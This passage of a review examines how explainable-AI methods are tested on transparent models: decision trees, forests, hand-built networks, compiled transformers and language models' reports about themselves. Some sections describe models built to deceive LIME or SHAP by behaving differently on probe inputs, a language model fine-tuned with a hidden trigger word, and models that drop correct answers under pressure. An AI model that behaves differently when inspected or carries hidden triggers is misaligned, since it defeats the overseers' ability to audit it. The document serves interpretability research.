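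Wang and Wang make the same point about Pixel Flipping, a close relative of Region Perturbation. Pixel Flipping is sound on a linear model if the explanation consists of products, but not if it consists of the weights alone. It also fails if the tester measures accuracy instead of the class's score. Suppose pixel A adds 5 to both the correct class and a rival, pixel B adds 3 to the correct class only, and the total scores are 8 for the correct class and 6 for the rival. Removing A lowers the correct class's score more, but the prediction stays right, 3 to 1. Removing B makes the prediction wrong, because the correct class then has 5 and the rival 6.

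When features interact in a tree, there may be no list of separate feature scores with zero infidelity. Take the lender that approves anyone with collateral or a clean record, and an applicant who has both. Removing either one doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. If the tree tests collateral first, the path explanation gives 1 to collateral and 0 to the record. Its infidelity, averaged over the three possible removals, is 1/3, the same as for an explanation that gives 0 to both. The best possible explanation gives 1/3 to each feature, and its infidelity is still 1/9.

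The study shows that an accurate list of the features a tree tested, with plausible weights, can score poorly, so a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. It doesn't establish that all four scores are faulty.

These scattered dots look nothing like the compact highlighted areas that people get from image networks, which is another objection to the test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge the difference and attribute it to the models, since convolutional networks detect local patterns and trees pick out individual pixels. This is a good reason not to expect the same numbers on a network. But the scores should still work on trees, because their definitions don't require important pixels to be next to each other.

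### Comparing right explanations with wrong ones

The study also lacks wrong explanations to compare with the right ones. A value of 0.79 would be quite useful if wrong explanations of the same images got 0.1, and useless if they got 0.8. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes judging a score by its "diagnosticity", the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

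$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

This requirement is weaker than requiring a perfect value, but it is closer to how people use the scores, mostly to choose between methods. A tester could check it on the trees by giving each image another image's explanation and counting how often the original explanation got the better score.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a comparison of this kind to test such scores on transparent models before Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who believed they were the first to test the scores on such models. Ge, Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on census records and film reviews, and used the features that mattered most to each model as the reference. They then ranked six sources of explanations, including the reference itself, by how many reference features each recovered, and checked whether deletion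 scores gave the same ranking.

The deletion scores did fairly well. Nearly all of them ranked the true explanation first when each explanation named one feature, and their rank correlations with the correct order were between 0.47 and 0.73. With six sources to rank, 0.73 means that 13 of the 15 pairs were in the right order. But when each explanation named two features of the census records, Anchor's explanations beat the true ones on all three deletion scores.

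That last result may again be due to a flawed reference. In a logistic regression, removing the two features that contribute most to the predicted class must lower its probability the most. If removing Anchor's choices lowered it further, the "true" features can't have been the ones with the largest contributions, unless the averages covered different records. Ge and colleagues propose a score based on finding small changes to the named features that alter the prediction. It matched the correct order perfectly on the census records and in 14 of 15 pairs on the reviews, but that order came from the same questionable reference.

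### Tests since 2025

Later studies agree that these scores can rank a wrong explanation above the right one, but give different reasons. Rawal and colleagues start with a one-split tree that outputs 1 when $X_1$ is above zero and ignores $X_2$. They explain its output at the point (2, 2) and apply PGI, which measures how much the output changes when random noise is added to the top-ranked feature. With little noise, $X_1$ stays above zero and PGI is 0 whether the explanation names the right feature or the wrong one. With more noise, PGI can distinguish the two explanations, but many of the altered points then lie outside the data. A tester would already need to know the correct explanation to choose the right amount of noise.

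They also tested PGI and its counterpart PGU, which adds noise to the features ranked as unimportant, on ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models base their predictions for real records on a protected attribute such as race, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that a harmless feature appears to matter. PGI failed to give the better score to the true explanation in three of the ten cases, and PGU failed in seven.

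Rawal and colleagues propose a replacement called AXE, which doesn't alter the inputs. It finds the records most similar on the explanation's top-ranked features alone and checks whether they have the same prediction. AXE was right in all ten cases, but the test favored it because the protected attribute determined every prediction on real records. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. It would give a good score to an unused feature that closely tracks a used one, and a poor score to a suppressor variable such as the clinic's coat weights.

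In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues add that a tester can choose the alterations so that PGI perfectly favours either LIME or SHAP. A score that uses the same alterations as a method will favour that method, whether or not those alterations suit the question.

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the disagreement isn't measurement error. They prove that infidelity and two common deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. In their view, "accurately reflects the model" leaves open what an explanation claims, which altered inputs bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. They cite Miró-Nicolau and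 colleagues' verdict as the kind of conclusion people reach when nobody justifies those choices. The example of the lender's applicant supports their view, because the two deletion scores conflict even though both results are true of the model. Removing the collateral changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is at its worst, while keeping only the collateral preserves the approval, so sufficiency is perfect.

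Their argument doesn't justify a score computed on inputs that make no sense for the model, and some recent work tries to rule such inputs out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of alterations included in the model's training. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, still measures how the output changes when part of the input is removed, but uses artificial data from which parts can be removed cleanly. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs, but for the applicant who has both collateral and a clean record, removing one part at a time would still suggest that neither mattered.

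## What the check shows about reasoning-completeness

An explanation can be true and still leave out most of what a model does. In a white-box check, the tester can see how much is missing because the model's full reasoning is known. Nauta and colleagues note, however, that reasoning-completeness depends mainly on which type of explanation a designer chooses, so researchers often assess it only qualitatively, by comparing types.

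A qualitative judgement might be that importance scores describe a forest "partly". Two very small forests show how much that word can hide.

### Two forests with the same importances

One lender approves applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, and another approves those who have at least one of the two. Each uses a forest of three trees. The first tree tests only the job, the second tests only the record, and the third tests the job and then, if the job doesn't settle the decision, the record. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and every tree trains on all of them. Each leaf holds the share of its training cases that the lender approved. The forest averages the three leaf values and approves if the average is above 0.5.

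| Applicant has | "Both" lender: three leaf values | Average | "Either" lender: three leaf values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Job only | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1 | 5/6 |
| Record only | 0, 1/2, 0 | 1/6 | 1/2, 1, 1 | 5/6 |
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 |

Each forest follows its lender's policy. To get the impurity importances, the software first scales each tree's scores to add up to 1. The first tree gives everything to the job and the second gives everything to the record. In the third tree, the job's split reduces impurity by 1/8 and the record's by 1/4, so the job gets a third and the record two thirds. The averages are

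$$\text{job}=\tfrac13\big(1+0+\tfrac13\big)=\tfrac49,\qquad \text{record}=\tfrac13\big(0+1+\tfrac23\big)=\tfrac59$$

in both forests. If a tester used these importances as the reference, an explanation with scores of exactly 4/9 and 5/9 would match it perfectly on any measure. But nobody could tell from it whether an applicant with a job and a poor record gets the loan.

Other scores have the same problem. For each feature in both forests, permutation importance is 1/4 and the average size of the Shapley values is 1/6. LIME also gives each feature a slope of 1/3 in both forests if it weights all four kinds of applicant equally. The scores match because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere, in the features and in the output, turns one forest into the other without changing any of these scores.

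The two lenders' explanations differ in LIME's intercept, which is −1/12 for the "both" lender and 5/12 for the "either" lender. With the intercept and the cut-off of 0.5, LIME's linear model reproduces all four decisions of each forest. A reader who sees only the two feature weights can't tell the lenders apart.

SHAP's scores for single predictions do differ between the forests. For an applicant with both a job and a clean record, SHAP gives each feature 5/24 in the first forest and 1/8 in the second. In both forests, the two scores are equal and positive. Given the base value and the scores for all four kinds of applicant, a reader could add them up to get the four outputs and work out the policy, but a table of those outputs would show it more directly. With twenty yes-or-no features, that table would have more than a million rows.

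### Grading what an explanation conveys

In an example this small, a tester can count how many decision rules fit an explanation. Two yes-or-no features allow 16 rules, including those that ignore one feature or both. If the reader learns only that both features matter, 10 rules remain. Importances of exactly 4/9 and 5/9, from a forest built in this way, reduce these to 8. They exclude only the two rules that depend on whether the features agree, since neither feature reduces impurity by itself under those rules. If the reader also learns that a job and a clean record can only help, two rules remain, "both" and "either". One more fact about how the features combine would identify the rule.

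It is impractical to count rules for a model with many features, but a tester can still examine different parts of the reasoning separately. The five levels below illustrate how to do this for a forest, but they are not an established measure.

| What to recover | A question the tester can answer from the model | "Both" lender | "Either" lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used | Which features can change the decision? | Job and record | Job and record |
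| Sign and size | How far does a job move the output on average? | Up by 1/3 | Up by 1/3 |
| Thresholds | Where does each test divide the applicants? | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Combinations | Does a job get an applicant with a poor record approved? | No | Yes |
| Merging of the trees | What if each tree voted, with a tie in a leaf counting as a refusal? | It would refuse everyone | Same decisions |

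The choice of threshold matters for numerical features, but not for yes-or-no ones. Suppose the trees tested for an income above 30,000 instead of a steady job. If no training applicant earned between 30,000 and 40,000, moving the threshold to 40,000 would leave every importance score unchanged. It could still change the decision for a new applicant who earns 35,000.

The last row shows why the account should include how the trees are combined, because someone could know every path in every tree and still get the decision wrong without knowing this. For an applicant with a job and a clean record, the first two trees of the "both" lender each reach a leaf with a value of 1/2, and the average across all three trees is 2/3. If the trees voted instead, the first two would vote to refuse and outvote the third.

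An explanation can convey combinations without sizes, so the levels aren't strictly cumulative. A tester should report them separately instead of adding them up. Only true content should count, since otherwise an explanation could get a higher grade just by including more claims. A low grade doesn't always mean the method is at fault. A method with access only to a model's decisions can't recover how the trees were merged, but its users should still know that this part is missing.

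### Rules extracted from a forest

Rules are the obvious way to convey combinations. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is already a rule, such as "$X_1\le 2.7$ and $X_3>1.4$" (*SR4-Fit*, 2026). But a forest contains thousands of these rules, so extraction methods have to select or merge them.

LionForests, a method that Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests*, describe in full, merges paths into one rule for one prediction. For a forest with two classes, it works as follows:

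1. It collects the paths of the trees that voted for the predicted class.
2. It works out how many of these paths are enough to guarantee the prediction. If 89 of 100 trees agreed, 51 will do.
3. It looks for a selection of that size that uses few features.
4. For each remaining feature, it takes the range of values that all the selected paths allow.
5. It joins the ranges into a single rule.

The software that Mollas and colleagues used averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting their votes, so a bare majority of trees isn't always enough to guarantee the prediction. LionForests therefore also requires the selected trees to keep the average on the right side of the cut-off.

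This method can distinguish the two lenders. For an applicant with both a job and a clean record, the "either" forest has two trees that approve because of the job alone, and those two trees are enough for the rule "if there is a steady job, approve". In the "both" forest, every selection large enough to guarantee approval includes both features.

The rule "If there is a steady job and a clean record, approve" is also true of the "either" lender, so it doesn't by itself show that both conditions are required. It would show this only if no shorter rule held, and LionForests doesn't guarantee the shortest rule, because it selects paths by approximate methods.

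The ranges are also easy to misread, because the edge of a range marks where the guarantee stops, which may be far from where the prediction changes. In an example about forged banknotes, one measurement had a value of 0.25, and the ranges of all the agreeing trees overlapped only between 0.21 and 0.29. Dropping ten of the paths would have widened the range to between 0.15 and 0.4.

The guarantee makes the rules long and narrow. Across the datasets that Mollas and colleagues tested, LionForests' rules had 7.66 conditions on average and applied to 1.26% of cases. Anchor's had 3.49 conditions and applied to 14.79%. CHIRPS, another method for forests, produced rules with 2.53 conditions that applied to 29.52%. The shorter rules left out measurements that affected the prediction. For one banknote, Anchor and CHIRPS both gave a rule with a single condition, on the measurement called variance.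 Setting another measurement, curtosis, to its minimum changed the prediction while that condition still held. LionForests' rule included a condition that ruled out this change.

Even LionForests can shorten a rule by moving information elsewhere. For one person in a census dataset, it reduced a rule from eleven conditions to four, none of which mentioned the person's native country. But the accompanying display listed two values for native country that could still change the prediction, so the four conditions guarantee the prediction only when combined with those exceptions. *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest* (Mylonas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version, for forests that predict several labels at once, that includes such exceptions in the rule itself.

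A LionForests rule covers one prediction, and the paper that introduced the method, *LionForests* (2019), acknowledges that it isn't suitable for inspecting a model. Other methods extract a set of rules for the whole forest. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) presents one that lets the user limit both the number of rules and the number of features that can interact within each rule. The second limit controls which combinations an explanation can express. If it is set to one, no rule can mention both the job and the record, although a weighted sum of single-feature rules could still reproduce the lender's decisions, as LIME's linear model did.

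### Surrogates that predict well for other reasons

A surrogate tree fitted to the decisions of the "both" forest would probably test one feature and then the other, and would get all four decisions right. It would correctly show how the features combine but leave out the forest's averaging. With larger forests, a surrogate can also get the features wrong.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve surrogate and rule-extraction methods on 11 simulated settings and 67 real datasets. It measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of a 500-tree forest and, separately, how closely the features each method used matched those the forest's trees split on. In one simulation, the class depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, and 18 other features had no direct effect. RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms,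 matched the forest's predictions best, but the features it used were a poor match for the forest's.

Nine of the twelve methods, including some usually described as rule extraction, could not copy the forest's reasoning because they learn only from its predictions. RuleFit, for example, grows new trees on those predictions and takes its rules from the new trees. The other three methods use the forest's own splits. One of these, inTrees, takes rules from the forest's paths, simplifies them and puts the selected ones in order. The first rule that fits a case decides the prediction, so inTrees may use the forest's conditions but doesn't combine them the way the forest does.

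The "most representative tree", the one tree in the forest most similar to the rest, is at the other extreme. Its features were the closest match to the forest's on the real datasets, but its predictions for numerical outcomes matched the forest's poorly. It can also be very large, with 671 splits in one simulation.

The structural measure that Mairhöfer and colleagues used covers only the first of the five levels. In a simulation with two features whose effects on the outcome depended on each other, ten methods got a perfect structural score because they used both features, but they did not all match the forest's predictions equally well. For the two lenders, a surrogate that replaced "both" with "either" would also get a perfect structural score.

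The table places the main types of explanation on the five levels.

| Explanation | Features | Sign and size | Thresholds | Combinations | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importances | Yes | Size only | No | No | No |
| One LionForests rule | For one prediction | No | Ranges known to be safe | For one prediction | No |
| inTrees rule list | Those in the selected rules | No | Yes, for those rules | Within each rule | Replaced by "first rule that fits" |
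| Surrogate tree | Its own, which may differ | Its own | Its own | Its own | No |
| Full forest | Yes | By calculation | Yes | By calculation | Yes |

### What completeness costs

Only the full forest contains everything. For the two lenders it would be a reasonable explanation, because each forest's four tests, seven leaves, average and cut-off fit on a few lines. The fraud model at Achmea, however, contained 1.3 million decisions. Reading one per second without a break would take 15 days, and the reader would still have to calculate how they combine. "By calculation" in the last row of the table therefore means that the information is present but no reader will get it without a computer.

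Nauta and colleagues therefore say that completeness must be balanced against compactness, the size of the explanation. The best short explanation isn't always an excerpt from the long one. For example, the rule "Approve only with both" accounts for every decision of the first lender's forest, although it describes none of the trees. An applicant would probably want that rule, while an engineer about to replace averaging with voting would need to know about the leaves with a value of 1/2.

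DFKI's catalogue describes one test of whether an explanation is sufficient, which checks whether cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction. The explanation "Approve only with both" would score well on this test if it came with the facts about each applicant. It would score equally well whether the model was a single tree, a linear model or a forest, so the test is closer to measuring output-completeness than reasoning-completeness.

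### How much explanation people can use

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examines what people learn from explanations that differ in truthfulness and completeness. The researchers built a music recommender that first chose artists by finding people with similar tastes, then chose songs with 100 "bagged" decision trees. These resemble a random forest, except each split usually considers every feature.

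The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. Kulesza and colleagues varied two properties. "Soundness", their word for correctness, depended on what the song explanation showed:

- High soundness: a sample of the 100 trees.
- Medium soundness: a single surrogate tree, trained on the ensemble's predictions.
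- Low soundness: a surrogate with only one feature.

The researchers varied completeness by changing how much of the rest of the system participants could see. The most complete version showed 15 similar listeners instead of five, the system's confidence in each song, and a flow chart of the whole process.

| Group | Soundness | Completeness | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
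| 2 | Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores |
| 3 | High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| 4 | Low | High | Second-best average score and the best balance of benefit to effort, but the three lowest trust ratings |

The score was the number of correct statements about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody scored above 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the full version to overwhelm people. They conclude that completeness helped understanding more than soundness did.

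Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The scoring may also have favoured the complete versions, because it gave credit for describing how the system chose artists, and only the two high-completeness groups had the flow chart that showed this.

The results nevertheless fit the distinction between knowing which features matter and knowing how they combine. Participants talked about features much more than about the process. One person in the first group, who had seen several of the trees, explained a recommendation by loudness alone. In the final questionnaire, only members of that group correctly said that the choice of songs depended on a combination of features. Describing the choice as a single path through a tree counted as a mistake, but the second group had seen only a single tree. A surrogate that predicts well can therefore still give people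 a false account of how the model works.

The study doesn't support printing out a whole model either. The example sheet for the high-soundness groups showed only four trees and conveyed the merging briefly, by reporting that 93 of the 100 trees had predicted that the listener would like the song. Even so, people in these groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times per person, against 3.3 for the others. The flow chart was unpopular, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with a concrete explanation of one case and offering the more abstract account on request.

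### Why synthetic data tests reveal less

A test on synthetic data can also provide evidence about reasoning-completeness, but according to Nauta and colleagues, this evidence concerns which features separate the classes, and not necessarily how the model combines them. Suppose a tester generates applicants under the "both" policy and trains a neural network that classifies all four kinds of applicant correctly. The tester then knows what the network decides and that it uses both features. But the network might add two weights and apply a cut-off, or it might test one feature only when the other is present. The tester could not check an explanation that described one of these processes, because they don't know which process the network uses.

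If the generated data have gaps, even the decision rule is uncertain. For example, when every applicant has both features or neither, the rules "both", "either" and "job alone" all reach 100% accuracy.

The scores in such tests also often measure only which features a method uses. In their simulations, Mairhöfer and colleagues recorded what share of the features with a real effect each method used, and what share of the irrelevant ones. In the simulation where the class depended on exactly one of two features being present, a method that used those two and no others got full marks, even if it combined them as "both". With a transparent model, the tester can catch that error by running the model on a case with both features and comparing the output with the one the explanation implies.

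## Whether a result carries over to opaque models

A white-box check tests an explanation method on models that don't need explaining, so to use the result, a tester has to infer how the method behaves on opaque models.

A failure on a white-box model is usually stronger evidence about opaque models than a pass is. If a method is said to work on any model, one clear failure on a simple model refutes that claim. A pass shows only that the method works on that kind of model. How much either result should change someone's mind depends on how often good and bad methods pass. The pass rates below are invented, and the last two columns assume that half of all methods work on deep networks (neural networks with many layers).

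| Model in the check | Pass rate of methods that work on deep networks | Pass rate of the others | Chance that the method works, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Realistic network with a known mechanism | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Decision tree | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The last row gives the strongest reason to discount a failure. A tree's output jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so a method that estimates slopes may fail on trees and still do well on a network whose output changes smoothly. Methods that need gradients, such as Guided Backpropagation, can't be tested on trees, because a tree's slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds.

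Someone with a black-box model doesn't know whether it is smooth. Many black boxes used on tabular data are random forests, whose outputs jump just as those of decision trees do, and a neural network can learn a very steep step. If an explanation method works only on smooth models, its users need to know that, and they need some evidence that their model is smooth.

There is also a theoretical reason to discount a pass on a white-box model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and co-authors that popular methods, including SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Exact SHAP scores are perfectly informative about a linear model, but the proof implies that this success doesn't carry over to neural networks in general.

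### Networks built to show one behaviour

One way to narrow the gap is to give a neural network a known mechanism. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand so that each shows one kind of behaviour. They also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the same data. Four of the behaviours were:

- **Weighted sum.** Each feature has a fixed weight.
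- **Cancellation.** One feature switches off another. A normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk of death, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.
- **Interaction.** One feature sets the weight of another. Salary might count for more in a credit score if the client is old.
- **OR.** The output is true if at least one input is true.

For the first three, a feature's expected score is the change in output when that feature is set to zero, with paired features removed in a fixed order. For OR, the true inputs share the credit equally. The table gives each method's mean squared error on the hand-built network, then on the trained one.

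| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.000, 0.006 | 0.175, 0.108 | 0.000, 0.124 | 3.287, 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000, 0.003 | 0.175, 0.060 | 0.000, 0.084 | 0.000, 0.034 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000, 0.001 | 0.055, 0.068 | 0.073, 0.074 | 0.010, 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000, 0.002 | 0.470, 0.574 | 0.128, 0.131 | 0.352, 0.180 |
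| LIME (linear) | 0.000, 0.001 | 0.179, 0.253 | 0.099, 0.104 | 0.064, 0.063 |

Input × Gradient multiplies a feature's value by the slope at the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. All five methods passed on the weighted sum, but each made errors on at least one other behaviour, so a pass on a linear function is weak evidence that a method will be accurate even on small networks.

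Some failures didn't carry over either. On cancellation, both gradient methods gave the two features zero attribution in the hand-built network, because it cancels an effect by pushing a unit into a range where its slope is zero. Their errors were smaller on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes are zero. On OR, the trained network gave almost exactly the same outputs as the hand-built one, yet Input × Gradient's error was 50 times smaller. This can happen because slopes depend on what a network does between the valid inputs, where two networks can differ even if they agree on every valid input.

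Other errors come from the benchmark's reference answer. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones, and an old client has a salary of 2 in rescaled units. The output is 6, and the reference answer is 6 for salary and 0 for age. The exact Shapley values are 4 and 2, because they average over both orders of removal. Shapley sampling would therefore fail this test even with unlimited samples, and its error was indeed about the same on both kinds of network. KernelSHAP estimates the same values, so most of its much larger error on cancellation must come from the estimation, which is a useful warning for any model.

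The benchmark also exposed a bug in the Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. One network has features that add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero. On the trained networks the faulty version's error was only 0.002, so a test on those alone would probably have missed the bug.

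Researchers fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a rare trigger word appears in the prompt. A good explanation of that response should point to the trigger, so each method's score is the credit it gives to the trigger divided by the positive credit it gives to all other words. The best of the five methods, which deletes one word at a time, scored 0.078. It scored 1.000 on a second version of the model, trained more aggressively to respond to the trigger. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, which suggests that rankings may carry over between models even when scores don't. But the aggressive training also cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from about 50% to 8%, so the methods did better on the version less like a model people would use.

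### Transformers compiled from programs

The effects of the inputs are known for the networks above, but some researchers also want to know which steps a network carries out and where. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this testable for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in its input, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads move information between positions, while components called MLPs work on each position separately.

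Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, depending on whether the operation uses one position or several.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each operation comes after the ones it needs.
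5. It reserves separate space in the lists for each result and writes out the weights.

One program calculates what share of the symbols so far are "x". For "xacx", an MLP first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If a method is used to find where the network recognises an "x", the only correct answer is the MLP.

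In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from the weights of the transformers they had been compiled into. The model reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. Counting only exact matches would have marked many correct programs as wrong.

That success may not extend beyond compiled networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and that each feature has its own space. Ordinary networks often pack many features into the same space. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the lists, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the parts that were entirely zero stay zero.

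### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to follow the program's circuit, meaning the parts that compute its output and the connections between them. During training, they replace a part's output on one input with its output on another. For example, while the network reads "xacx", they might replace the output of the part that should recognise "x" with what it produced for "aaaa". With this swap, the program would find no "x" and output 0 everywhere, so the training penalises the network for any other output.

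This isn't enough, because parts outside the circuit could still help to produce the output. The training therefore swaps those parts too and penalises any change. With $b$ the original input, $s$ the source of the swapped values and $y_b$ the correct output, it minimises a weighted sum of

$$L\big(P_V(b,s),N_V(b,s)\big)+L\big(y_b,N_U(b,s)\big)+L\big(y_b,N(b)\big).$$

$P_V$ and $N_V$ are the outputs of the program and the network after a swap at step $V$, $N_U$ is the network's output after a swap outside the circuit, and $L$ measures the error. The last term keeps the network accurate when nothing is swapped.

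The benchmark has 86 such networks, and the main comparison used 16 of them to test five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, hadn't shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

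There is some evidence that these networks are more realistic than Tracr's. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and removing the parts that ACDC rejects affects their accuracy more as it would in an ordinarily trained network. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models.

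Their own results give reason for caution about that argument. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. This may explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly, in which case their failure reflects the training more than the methods. The output also sometimes changed when the researchers set parts outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping in values from another input. They note that many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable, but the circuits used as the reference may also be incomplete.

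More basically, every circuit here assigns its steps to particular heads and MLPs. Ordinary networks don't divide so neatly, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations may span layers. Training also produces methods that people wouldn't think to write down. One small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, by using Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this only afterwards. An explanation method could recover every human-written program in the benchmark and still miss a mechanism like that.

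Researchers can at least use the circuits to test explanations given in words. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on these networks with a set of 84 circuits and 163 labelled parts. The program determines the role of each part, so a tester can compare an AI agent's description of a part with its known role.

### Language models that report their own weights

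A language model can also explain itself, and fine-tuning can give it preferences to explain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between condos, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

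To find out what the models had learned, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the models' new choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't access their earlier choices. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the fitted ones.

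| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports for other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, the network couldn't have produced these reports from common sense. But the study compares the reports with weights inferred from the network's choices, not with its internals. A logistic regression can describe those choices well even if the network reaches them in some other way, so the study tests whether the reports match behaviour, which is closer to testing fidelity than to a full white-box check.

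Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that they hadn't installed, such as which cereal the models would choose for Jean Valjean. Training on correct reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but these weights weren't random, so a model could use common sense both to choose a cereal and to describe its weights. The two would then agree even if the report didn't draw on the process behind the choice.

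Even for installed preferences, it is unclear where the reports come from. Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning might have taught the models to give accurate reports without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites related work as evidence that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the controls but argue that accuracy can't establish introspection, because a model could report a fact about itself correctly without representing its own internal states as such.

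In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals they could examine. Models of several sizes learned to make the right choices, but in the main comparison only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report them accurately. A tuned version of that model learned to behave as intended before it learned to describe its behavior accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

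Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choices and reports depended on the same learned weights. In 32 pairs of models, the similarity between the two patterns of dependence averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. These figures come from integrated gradients, itself a post-hoc method, so they checked them by switching parts of the models on and off. The parts that mattered most for one task contributed more to the other task in accurate reporters than in inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong.

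### Reports about behaviour that nobody installed

Tests of ordinary behaviour have been much less favourable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model versions to predict how often they would do things such as drop a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with measured rates on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Those general answers serve as a control, like the constant explainer in a white-box check.

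Behaviour rates are different from attribute weights, so the study doesn't contradict Plunkett and colleagues. But it shows that a model that accurately reports its installed preferences may not report everything else accurately.

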